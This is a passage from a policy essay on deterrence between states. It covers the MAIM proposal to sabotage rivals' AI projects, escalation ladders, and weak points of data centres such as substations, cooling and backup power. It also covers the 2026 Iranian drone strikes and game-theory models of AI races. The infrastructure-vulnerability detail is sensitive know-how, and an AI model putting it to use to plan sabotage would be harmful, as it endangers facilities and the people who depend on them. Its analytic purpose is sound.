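Weak cyber operations are also weak punishments, so a state that could retaliate only by cutting power for a few hours needs some other threat to deter its rival. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that the view that cyber operations have limited use ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answers that hacking can be useful in many situations but is less effective for more important and urgent goals.

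Retaliation for a blackout would be important and urgent. A government that wanted to respond in kind within days would not have time to break into its rival's grid, explore it and test its tools, so it would need to have access already. Even a state that only wanted to deter attacks would therefore have a reason to hide hackers in its rival's grid in peacetime, and they would look just like the hackers of a state preparing to attack.

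## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI development called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and if every government expects this, none should try.

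*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If that state lost control of its AI, other countries would also be in danger. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if its owners claimed to have peaceful aims.

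The main example of a project that is supposed to trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build better AIs. Ordinary AI development isn't supposed to trigger it. A country that started a recursion while a few months ahead might pull so far ahead that its rivals could never catch up.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation ladder for a state trying to stop a rival's AI project. The state would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If the rival carried on, the state could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the rival a chance to back down.

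Hendrycks and his co-authors also proposed measures to keep deterrence stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how, and allow some inspection of their data centres. They would build the data centres far from towns, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival suspected a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

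### How this differs from protecting a power grid

Sabotaging an AI project both punishes the rival and sets back the project, whereas retaliating for a blackout only punishes. MAIM therefore combines deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is why MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, whoever the saboteur is.

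They are probably right about the general threat, but covert sabotage is a poor warning. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, their government doesn't learn what other states will tolerate. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant similarly blamed a contractor for the work of Russian hackers.

MAIM may also require a state to attack first, against a country that has only trained an AI model on its own territory. A state that deters attacks on its grid, by contrast, acts only after it is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's approach preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, a RAND researcher who has criticised MAIM since 2025, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. He argues that the nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain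 by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

### What a saboteur could target

A saboteur has several ways to slow an AI project. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as resources that one country can build up and another can try to degrade.

The training run is the most direct target, but developers track a model's performance closely during training. MIRI expects them to notice any interference and go back to a copy saved before the damage. Corruption subtle enough to escape notice would waste far more of their time, but is presumably much harder to achieve.

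Malware that wrecks equipment would be harder to recover from. Stuxnet destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but MIRI estimates it affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Computing hardware may be harder to destroy in bulk, because different companies use different chips, and staff who see machines failing can cut power to the rest.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a saboteur working inside a data centre could damage network equipment or tamper with software. It cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern rather than incidents. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American policy institute IAPS, calls AI data centres likely tempting targets for China and Russia, but this is a judgement about what those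 states might want.

An attack on suppliers could affect every developer in a country. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. But this would be hard to hide and might also cut off the attacker's own developers. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a milder, open version of the same idea.

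#### Electricity

Hackers with access to a power company could stop an AI project without entering the developer's network. GovAI estimated that causing a very large blackout would require attacking dozens to hundreds of targets, but a single data centre probably draws its power through only a few substations. Access like Volt Typhoon's, if it extended to the power company's control systems, could therefore be more useful against one AI site than against a whole region.

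A short power cut would barely delay a training run. If a 90-day run stops for six hours, it loses about 0.3% of its scheduled time, plus any progress since the last saved copy. Delaying it by a month would take about 120 such interruptions or one month-long outage. The longest outages caused by cyberattacks in Ukraine lasted less than a day.

Backup power makes this harder still. Data centres have batteries and generators, and Amazon says its sites also have redundant connections for power and water. But if a large diesel generator produces about 3 megawatts, the 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle would need roughly 350 of them to run everything, plus regular fuel deliveries. An operator might reasonably protect only the cooling and the stored data, and let the training run stop. Sites with their own gas plants depend less on the grid but need a working pipeline.

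The cooling system is another weak point. According to Clancy and Naugle, server racks that use more than about 100 kilowatts require liquid cooling, so they can't run for long if it fails.

Developers can also spread their work over several sites, though this protects them less if the sites share a grid. Amazon keeps the data centre zones in each of its regions within 100 kilometres of one another, so one large blackout could force all of them onto backup power at once.

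If governments took MAIM seriously, they would have a new reason to keep hackers in the networks of each other's power companies. If a utility near a large computing centre discovered these hackers, it couldn't tell whether they meant to stop a training run or to black out the area at the start of a war.

### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The best evidence about physical attacks comes from the 2026 war with Iran. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the two in the Emirates were "directly struck", while a drone landed near the one in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle attribute the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

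Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* reports that the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region, while the third kept running under heavier traffic. The strikes also affected one zone in Bahrain. Banking apps and company software in the region went down, but AP described the disruption as localised and limited.

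The repairs took much longer than after any of the known cyberattacks on power supplies. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used on the fires caused further damage. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost.

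The strikes don't seem to have interrupted any important AI work. The damaged buildings were general cloud-computing facilities, which are usually far smaller than AI data centres, and no developer has said that it lost a training run. Customers who used AI services through those sites presumably lost access to them, along with the sites' other services. In April Iran threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, a much more important AI target, but didn't carry out the threat.

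The larger effect may be on what gets built. OpenAI had planned to take about 1 gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, a share that would cost at least $50 billion to build and equip. By September it hadn't signed a lease. OpenAI didn't comment, and it may have had other reasons for not signing, but the *Journal* also found that the war had changed how investors see the region. Officials in the Emirates have suggested putting data centres underground or installing anti-drone defences beside them.

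Iran's strikes show that cheap drones can disable a data centre for months, at least within range of a hostile state. They are weaker evidence about MAIM as a strategy, because Iran was already at war and was hitting American property generally, with no sign that it meant to prevent superintelligence. They also do not show how a nuclear power would react if someone bombed its most valuable AI project in peacetime.

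### Objections and replies

#### Rivals may misjudge each other's progress

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a state has to know what its rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that visible signs such as chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it owed much to better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, in many laboratories at once. More spying would help, but the rival can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor its research or steal it.

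Arnold describes two mistakes American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that put China ahead.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of these but also mistake 10% of the other 98 for such bids. On average, they would raise 1.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

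Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They want governments to check the location of chips and use AI to help inspect data centres. They also expect recursive self-improvement by AI to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

The first point is only a partial answer. Frightened governments may well act on bad information anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to act will find it harder to wait for better information. Inspections would help more, if the two sides could agree on them.

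#### The red lines are vague

In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no comparable trigger. If the United States approaches superintelligence gradually, each step may be too small to justify an attack, leaving China with no clear point at which to object. Strategists call this problem salami slicing.

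A ban on fully automated research doesn't quite solve this problem. Developers already use AI in their research, and MIRI expects the resulting speed-up to grow smoothly. A model that becomes better at programming usually also becomes better at building AI. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it new tools, so even they may not know in advance what it will be able to do.

MIRI also finds a circular argument in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

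Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise limits. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid in a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what it would retaliate for. Governments could start with rough limits and refine them by talking to each other.

The grid is a weak example of deterrence, because America's rivals may have left it alone for other reasons. It also differs from AI because everyone can see a blackout, so the victim can decide afterwards whether it was bad enough to deserve a response. If a government waits to see the effects of a rival's superintelligence, it may be too late to respond.

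MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors can find a chip factory far more easily than an automated research project. But this limit would mean giving up, or at least postponing, many of the benefits of advanced AI, which makes it harder to imagine governments agreeing.

#### Sabotage may only delay a project

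Companies can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere and restart from saved copies. The MIRI essay gives a participant's account of exercises that simulated an AI race between the United States and China. Players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped AI development. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

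An example shows why it matters whether sabotage delays a project or stops it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and it has a 0.6 chance of success. The expected gain of 60 justifies the cost. If sabotage reduced the chance to 0.1, the expected gain would be 10, less than the cost, and the state would do better not to start. If sabotage only caused delays and left the chance at 0.5, the expected gain would be 50 and the state would go ahead.

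Even effective sabotage may not persuade a state to abandon a project it has already paid for. Once it has spent the 20, a 0.1 chance of gaining 100 is still better than nothing. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND make a similar point in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, because it loses the project either way.

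Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop superintelligence. A state that had to defend its project would have less to spend on research. A rival that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, which would help others decide what to do next.

Delay could be more useful than the critics think. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so a six-month delay to the leading American project would have erased that lead. Such a delay might prevent one country from having superintelligence alone, which is MAIM's main purpose, even though it wouldn't prevent anyone from building it. A commenter defending MAIM beneath their article argues that stealing a model's weights would also be a kind of sabotage, because it closes the gap.

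The benefit disappears if both sides sabotage each other equally, since the leader then stays ahead. Sabotage may also become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge computing centres unnecessary, and smaller sites would be harder to find and attack.

#### Developers may harden their projects

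MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, but their owners have many reasons to protect them. Security measures that stop foreign saboteurs also protect against thieves, other criminals and angry employees.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites designed to protect AI models from the most advanced states, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The sites would strictly separate the parts of the system and let data cross some connections in only one direction. They are designed for inference, which means running a finished model. Training would probably be harder to protect, because it takes more machines and researchers constantly change what they are doing.

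Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening would take so long and cost so much that a developer would fall behind. They also say data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. The officials in the Emirates are considering it nonetheless, at what the *Journal* called enormous cost. A superpower that expected an attack would probably be willing to pay as well.

Partial hardening could be the most dangerous outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if frontier projects became very resistant to hackers and spies, a rival would lose its less escalatory options and could threaten them only with missiles.

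Some RAND researchers want to abandon mutual vulnerability. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry that could survive an attack. This is deterrence by denial, and it would remove much of the temptation to strike first, but it would do nothing to stop a country from building superintelligence. Mazarr accepts this because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so no single advance would let one country dominate the rest.

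#### An attack could start a war

Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If so, they wouldn't carry out their threat of sabotage, and the Americans would have no reason to fear it.

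Governments might also attack too early. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that thinks it is close to superintelligence also has a reason to hurry, because superintelligence may allow it to prevent any attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world is itself an act of aggression and sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand the danger. Escalating responses in known steps would at least be safer than improvising in a panic.

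It might be, but their comparison with Iran isn't reassuring. They wrote in September 2025, when American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme could look like a limited use of force. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones were hitting American data centres. Several disputes contributed to that war, so it doesn't prove that preemption always escalates. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

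### The "suicide region"

Fear of catastrophe helped keep the nuclear powers from war. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that the same fear would not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

Two states are close to being able to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI that works as intended, p the chance that it does, D the cost to each state of a global catastrophe if it doesn't, and I the cost of deploying it. S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. The state that deploys first can expect

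(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the state that waits can expect

SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hurt both states whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a state compares its options. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)p), however large D is.

A state with no rival would deploy AGI only if it expected to gain, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ ((1 − S)p). A state with a rival will deploy at a lower V, because going first is the better choice even though it expects to lose by it. Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region".

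Suppose I is 10, p is 0.5, D is 200 and the second state gets nothing. States race once V passes 20, but a state on its own would wait until V passed 220. If D doubles to 400, the threshold for racing stays at 20 while the threshold for a state on its own rises to 420, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where p is the chance that a first strike destroys all of the enemy's missiles. With the same numbers and V at 100, the two situations look like this:

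| | Expected result of acting first | Expected result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Race to AGI | −60 | −100 |
| Nuclear standoff | −60 | 0 |

Acting first is equally bad in the standoff and the race, but waiting has different results. In the standoff, a state that waits keeps the peace because its enemy fears a second strike and holds back. In the race, the losing state can't strike back at a rival with AGI, and its restraint doesn't make the rival's AGI any safer.

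#### What the result depends on

The cancellation holds only if waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. In Tan's model, if one state doesn't deploy AGI, the other will, with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives a different result. Tan assumes that the race has already started, but in the RAND model states choose whether to race, and they can settle on restraint if they fear the catastrophe more than they value being first.

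The model also leaves out sabotage, which is central to MAIM. Suppose that a state which waits can stop its rival's project with probability q, in which case nobody deploys AGI and the payoff is 0. In the example, waiting then yields −(1 − q) × 100, which is better than −60 if q is above 0.4. The size of the catastrophe matters again, since a larger D makes stopping the rival more valuable. If sabotage also carries a 10% chance of a war with a payoff of −300, the expected payoff of waiting falls by 30, and q has to be above 0.7. This calculation ignores the rival's own sabotage, but it shows that the argument depends on how likely sabotage is to stop the rival and how likely it is to start a war. If the critics are right that sabotage only delays a project, q is close to zero and Tan's conclusion holds again.

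The incentive to go first also depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. If the two states shared it equally, neither would gain by going first. In the example, a share of about 48% for the second state would be enough to stop both from deploying before it was in their joint interest. Tan suggests agreeing on such a share in advance, but it is hard to see who would make a state with superintelligence keep its promise.

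Tan's results raise two problems for MAIM's supporters. The first is that inspections might calm both sides while AGI is far away, but when AGI is close, the losing state would learn from them how little time it had left and might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The second is that the states most worried about safety might race hardest. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the state would race even if AGI were otherwise worthless.

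### Whether deterrence is better than racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that a race has a clear winner, because a rival could steal or sabotage the leading model and the leader could lose control of its own AI. They also deny that states have to race. In July 2025, they thought that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and many developers still published their models.

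They illustrate this with a simple game. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races. If only one races, it also gets 3, because the extra danger roughly offsets its extra power, while the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, so they alone don't justify restraint.

The case depends on their further claim that a state can influence its rival. Suppose the rival races with probability 0.9 if the state races, but only 0.3 if it holds back. Racing then yields 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, while restraint yields 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the rival would race with probability 0.9 in either case, restraint yields only 0.3, less than the 1.2 from racing. They therefore disagree with Tan largely about whether the rival's behaviour is already fixed.

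Deterrence is one way to change that behaviour, and they think it deserves serious consideration, especially if catastrophe or domination seems near. It might slow AI development long enough for researchers to make it safer. But they worry about escalation and couldn't determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race was more likely to lead to nuclear war. They also suspect that states in such a standoff would train AIs to seek power over their rivals, which could make the AIs harder to control. They prefer international cooperation, with deterrence as a possible supplement.

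Their cautious view seems about right. MAIM is easier to defend as an alternative to an all-out race than as a stable system that could last for decades.

### Whether any state has adopted MAIM

No government has publicly adopted MAIM. Hendrycks and Schmidt's TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, urges the United States to make its threats clear to rivals, which suggests it had not yet done so. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

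Intelligence agencies may be preparing to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that military hackers need little justification to develop attacks on a rival's data centres, since preparing such attacks is their job. That is plausible, though nobody has shown publicly that they have done it. Such preparations would make sabotage possible, but they wouldn't deter a rival that didn't know about them.

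## What the record shows about deterrence

If fear of retaliation restrains states, the public record should fit three predictions. States should keep spying on power companies and AI developers, and keep pre-positioning, because victims rarely punish either activity severely. They should seldom sabotage the power supply of a state that can retaliate severely. Most sabotage that does happen should target states that can't retaliate in kind or are already at war with the attacker.

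Spying and pre-positioning have continued, but this is a weak test of deterrence because someone who thinks deterrence is useless in cyberspace would predict the same. The known attacks on power supplies are a better test, though there are few of them.

| Attack | Were the two sides fighting? | Could the victim retaliate strongly? | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Yes, though Russia denied it | No | Outages of one to six hours |
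| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes, openly | Partly | One attempt stopped, one outage of less than a day |
| Poland, December 2025 | No | Yes, with its allies | None |
| Venezuela, January 2026 (if hackers were involved) | Yes, during an American raid | No | Outages of minutes to 36 hours |
| Britain, July 2026 (if Iran was responsible) | Not directly | Yes | None known |

Every attack in the table that cut off customers' power was part of a war or a military raid, as the argument predicts. At first, Ukraine could hardly have responded with similar attacks. Specialists told Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017, *Invisible Digital Front*) that Ukraine's security service had once closed its cyber department after a year, and that the reopened department lacked money and staff.

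Ukraine has since become much better at hacking. Its armed forces say their cyber operations cost Russia $220 million in direct losses in one year, according to Kyiv Post's *Cyber Attacks Inflicted $220 mln Losses on Russia, Says Kyiv*. That is a wartime claim about an enemy, but even a much smaller figure would mean each country can now hurt the other this way. Russia has continued its attacks anyway. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, says it repelled more than 3,000 attacks in 2025, most of them against digital services or important companies in energy, transport and defence. Two countries already bombing each other presumably have little to fear from more cyberattacks, so mutual vulnerability probably does little to limit hacking once a war has begun.

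The cases are also less independent than they appear in the table. Sandworm carried out all the Ukrainian attacks, so they are mainly evidence of how one Russian unit treated one neighbouring country.

### Poland and Britain

Poland belongs to NATO and wasn't at war with Russia, yet Russian hackers attacked at least 30 of its wind and solar farms and two heat plants. A defender of deterrence could argue that the hackers deliberately limited the damage. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) describes the aim as disrupting communication between the renewable sites and the grid companies. The farms kept generating power, even though Polish investigators thought the hackers had enough access to stop them.

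However, the hackers also tried repeatedly to wipe computers at the larger heat plant, and security software seems to have stopped them. The harm was small at least partly because a defence worked, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the Russians were willing to do.

Britain and the EU blamed the FSB and announced sanctions more than six months later. In the theory's inequality, the chances of attribution and of some response were both high, but the loss to Russia was small. Russia may have expected a loss it could tolerate.

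Poland's neighbours have had similar trouble. AP's *Most serious cyberattacks against the UK now from Russia, Iran and China* (2026) reports that Swedish authorities blamed a pro-Russian group with links to Russia's intelligence services for a cyberattack on a heating plant in 2025. Denmark and Norway have also warned of Russian-linked hackers targeting their infrastructure. All four countries are in NATO, so its protection doesn't prevent small attacks.

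Perhaps deterrence prevents only serious attacks. This is a reasonable claim, but its supporters have to define "serious" beforehand, or they can dismiss every attack that happens as too small to matter. If a serious attack is one that leaves 100,000 customers without power for several hours, the Ukrainian attack of 2015 counts and the Polish and British ones don't, so the record still fits the prediction.

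Britain's nuclear weapons did not deter a cyberattack that took a small power plant there offline for four days. BusinessToday's *Landmark hit* quotes a government source who called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". The plant was far too small to fall under the rules that require important generators to report cyberattacks. Experts cited in the article thought that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard wanted to demonstrate what they could do.

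If they were right, Iran may have chosen a tiny plant to avoid a severe response, which would suggest that deterrence was working at higher levels. But the hackers may just have attacked the first generator they could get into. Iran also had less to lose than a country at peace, since it was already at war with Britain's main ally.

### Why success leaves nothing to observe

In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) imagine that a country, Purple, threatens to answer any attack on its infrastructure with a nuclear strike, and its rival, Green, does not attack. Either the threat worked or Green never planned to attack, and an outsider usually can't tell which. A visible attack shows that deterrence failed, but the only evidence that it succeeded is a decision made in private.

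Long periods without an attack are weak evidence that deterrence works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of ten quiet years is 95% if deterrence works and 90% if the rivals have no reason to attack. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after ten quiet years, put the chance that deterrence is responsible at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, barely above the 50% they started with.

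A more informative case would be a state that had a strong reason to attack and the ability to do it, but held back. Russia's treatment of the United States since 2022 comes closest. The United States was arming Ukraine, and Russian hackers had spent years studying American energy companies and practising on Ukrainian ones. There is no public evidence that Russian hackers cut off power in the United States.

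But Russia didn't bomb American arms depots either. Fear of a war with a nuclear-armed alliance would explain both decisions. Russia's restraint is fairly good evidence that military deterrence works, but it doesn't show that Russian leaders feared cyberattacks on their own substations.

### Other reasons for restraint

#### Technical difficulty

Russia has had little reason to spare Ukraine's grid, which it has bombed heavily, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Yet Russian hackers caused only short outages. A study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that Russian cyberattacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion but had done negligible damage since. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) also found that hacking had neither replaced conventional fighting nor added much to it, although Russia had long been inside Ukrainian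 networks.

This suggests that large blackouts are rare mainly because they are hard to cause. Missiles complicate the comparison, because a state that can bomb a power station has less need to hack it. China couldn't bomb power stations in Ohio without starting a much larger war, so it might put more effort into hacking them.

Sandworm blacked out part of Kyiv for an hour in 2016, so American, Chinese and Russian hackers can presumably do the same to a town in a rival country. Something other than difficulty must explain why they haven't caused even small blackouts there.

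#### Nothing to gain yet

An hour-long blackout in an American town would achieve very little for China. It would alarm the public and prompt every utility in the country to look for intruders, and China would probably lose some of its access. China's strongest reason to attack would come in a war over Taiwan. That war hasn't happened, so we can infer little from China's restraint so far about what it would do in one.

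#### Saving access

A state may also leave the power on to keep its access for a later crisis or war, as the Atlantic Council paper on the grid suggests China might. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese strategy, argues more broadly in her 2025 book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that China developed cyber, space and precision missile forces to gain leverage over stronger opponents without threatening to use nuclear weapons first. On that view, China would want to keep its access to American infrastructure until it needed the leverage.

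Access to a network can also be worth more for spying than for sabotage. Some of Kostyuk and Zhukov's interviewees pointed out that Ukrainian networks generally used Russian hardware and software, so Moscow could already spy on Ukraine and might have lost valuable sources by attacking.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Technical difficulty probably rules out most attempts at a national blackout. Fear of a wider war and the lack of anything to gain probably explain most of the restraint about causing smaller ones. The mutual vulnerability of power grids may strengthen that restraint, but all the known cases can be explained without it.

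### Do hackers retaliate against each other?

If the threat of cyber retaliation restrains hackers, then hackers should at least sometimes retaliate. Kostyuk and Zhukov looked for such retaliation in Ukraine. They gathered records of 1,841 cyberattacks between August 2013 and February 2016, most of them minor, such as flooding a website with traffic. They also gathered records of 26,289 violent events from the fighting in the east, each reported by more than one source.

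They then built a statistical model with four daily series, covering each side's hacking and physical attacks. It predicts each day's figures from the previous days' figures in all four series. If a burst of pro-Ukrainian hacking usually provoked a pro-Russian response, for example, the first would help predict the second.

In the model, government and rebel forces responded to each other's physical attacks, but neither side's hackers responded noticeably to the other's hacking or to events on the battlefield. After 30 days, rebel attacks accounted for 7% of the variation in government attacks, and government attacks accounted for 12% of the variation in rebel attacks. Hacking accounted for at most 2% of the variation in physical violence. A similar analysis of 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria also found that the timing of the hacking was unrelated to the fighting.

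These results are evidence against the idea that hackers restrain each other by retaliating in kind. But many of the Ukrainian attackers were volunteers who didn't take orders from a government, and a defaced website doesn't warrant the same response as a blackout. Kostyuk and Zhukov also focused on whether hacking can force an enemy to stop fighting, which is harder than deterring an attack that hasn't begun.

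### Would the public support retaliation?

An attacker has to guess whether the victim's government would retaliate, and in a democracy that depends partly on voters. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Amazon's online labour market, and described the results in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. Each person read about one attack on American infrastructure. Schneider's slides *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) list nine versions, all about a power plant. The attackers used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and caused economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout.

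When the attack killed thousands, 42% of respondents who read about hacking supported airstrikes, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one with comparable deaths. If the respondents were divided evenly, only about 120 people read each version, so chance could explain much of the 13-point gap between hacking and a conventional attack. The overall finding is more reliable because it draws on all nine versions.

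Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a deadly cyberattack, or may doubt that anyone could identify the attacker. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on secrecy and retaliation, notes that the reason remains unclear, partly because people have similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. In another survey of about 1,000 Americans, reported by The Washington Post, mutual vulnerability restrained the victim rather than the attacker, as many people were reluctant to support a long cyberwar for fear that the United States would suffer more than its less connected opponents.

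The amount of damage also affects how harshly people want to retaliate. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, varied several features of an imaginary attack at once. American respondents generally supported retaliation in kind, but wanted a harsher response as deaths and economic losses rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorists than against individual hackers. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that respondents treated billions of dollars of damage about as seriously as several deaths.

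An attacker might therefore expect little retaliation for a brief outage and a great deal for a long one. Denying involvement may help keep the response mild. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are more likely to provoke retaliation, but that the retaliation is less intense. The sanctions over Poland fit this fairly well, though one case can't show that Russia's denials made the response milder.

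The survey results suggest that r, the chance of retaliation, rises with the damage an attack causes, which would explain why states try small attacks and avoid large ones. But surveys like these don't predict what a president would do during a real blackout, because the people who answered them weren't living through one.

### What players do with cyber weapons

War games let researchers observe the kinds of decisions that governments keep secret. In Tantalus, a game designed by Booth and Reddie's team, each player runs a country and chooses an action, such as an attack. Players then receive threats from one another, and anyone whose plan is affected can change it. The researchers can then count the attacks that players planned but abandoned because of a threat.

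In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a cyberattack as a conventional one. Threats to retaliate by hacking were less effective than nuclear threats. Players also made far fewer threats when they expected a cyberattack, apparently because they had accepted that hackers would get in anyway.

This is the most direct evidence that deterrence can stop cyberattacks, but it supports the claim that states can deter hacking with threats of some sort more than the claim that the ability to hack back deters it. According to Sandia's *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, the designers had released the game to the public, so the players may have had little in common with heads of government. The players also risked less than a government would, because they could start another game if they lost.

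The players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were more experienced. Most of the 580 had worked for at least 15 years, and many had worked in government, the military or universities. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had taken a disputed region. Some teams had a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system by hacking, some learned that the neighbour could do the same to theirs, some faced both conditions, and some faced neither.

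Among the teams that could hack the neighbour's system and were safe from hacking themselves, 45% used their access in the first, milder scenario, and 82% used it in the second, after the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Among the players whose teams were vulnerable and had no access of their own, about 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that being vulnerable made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons.

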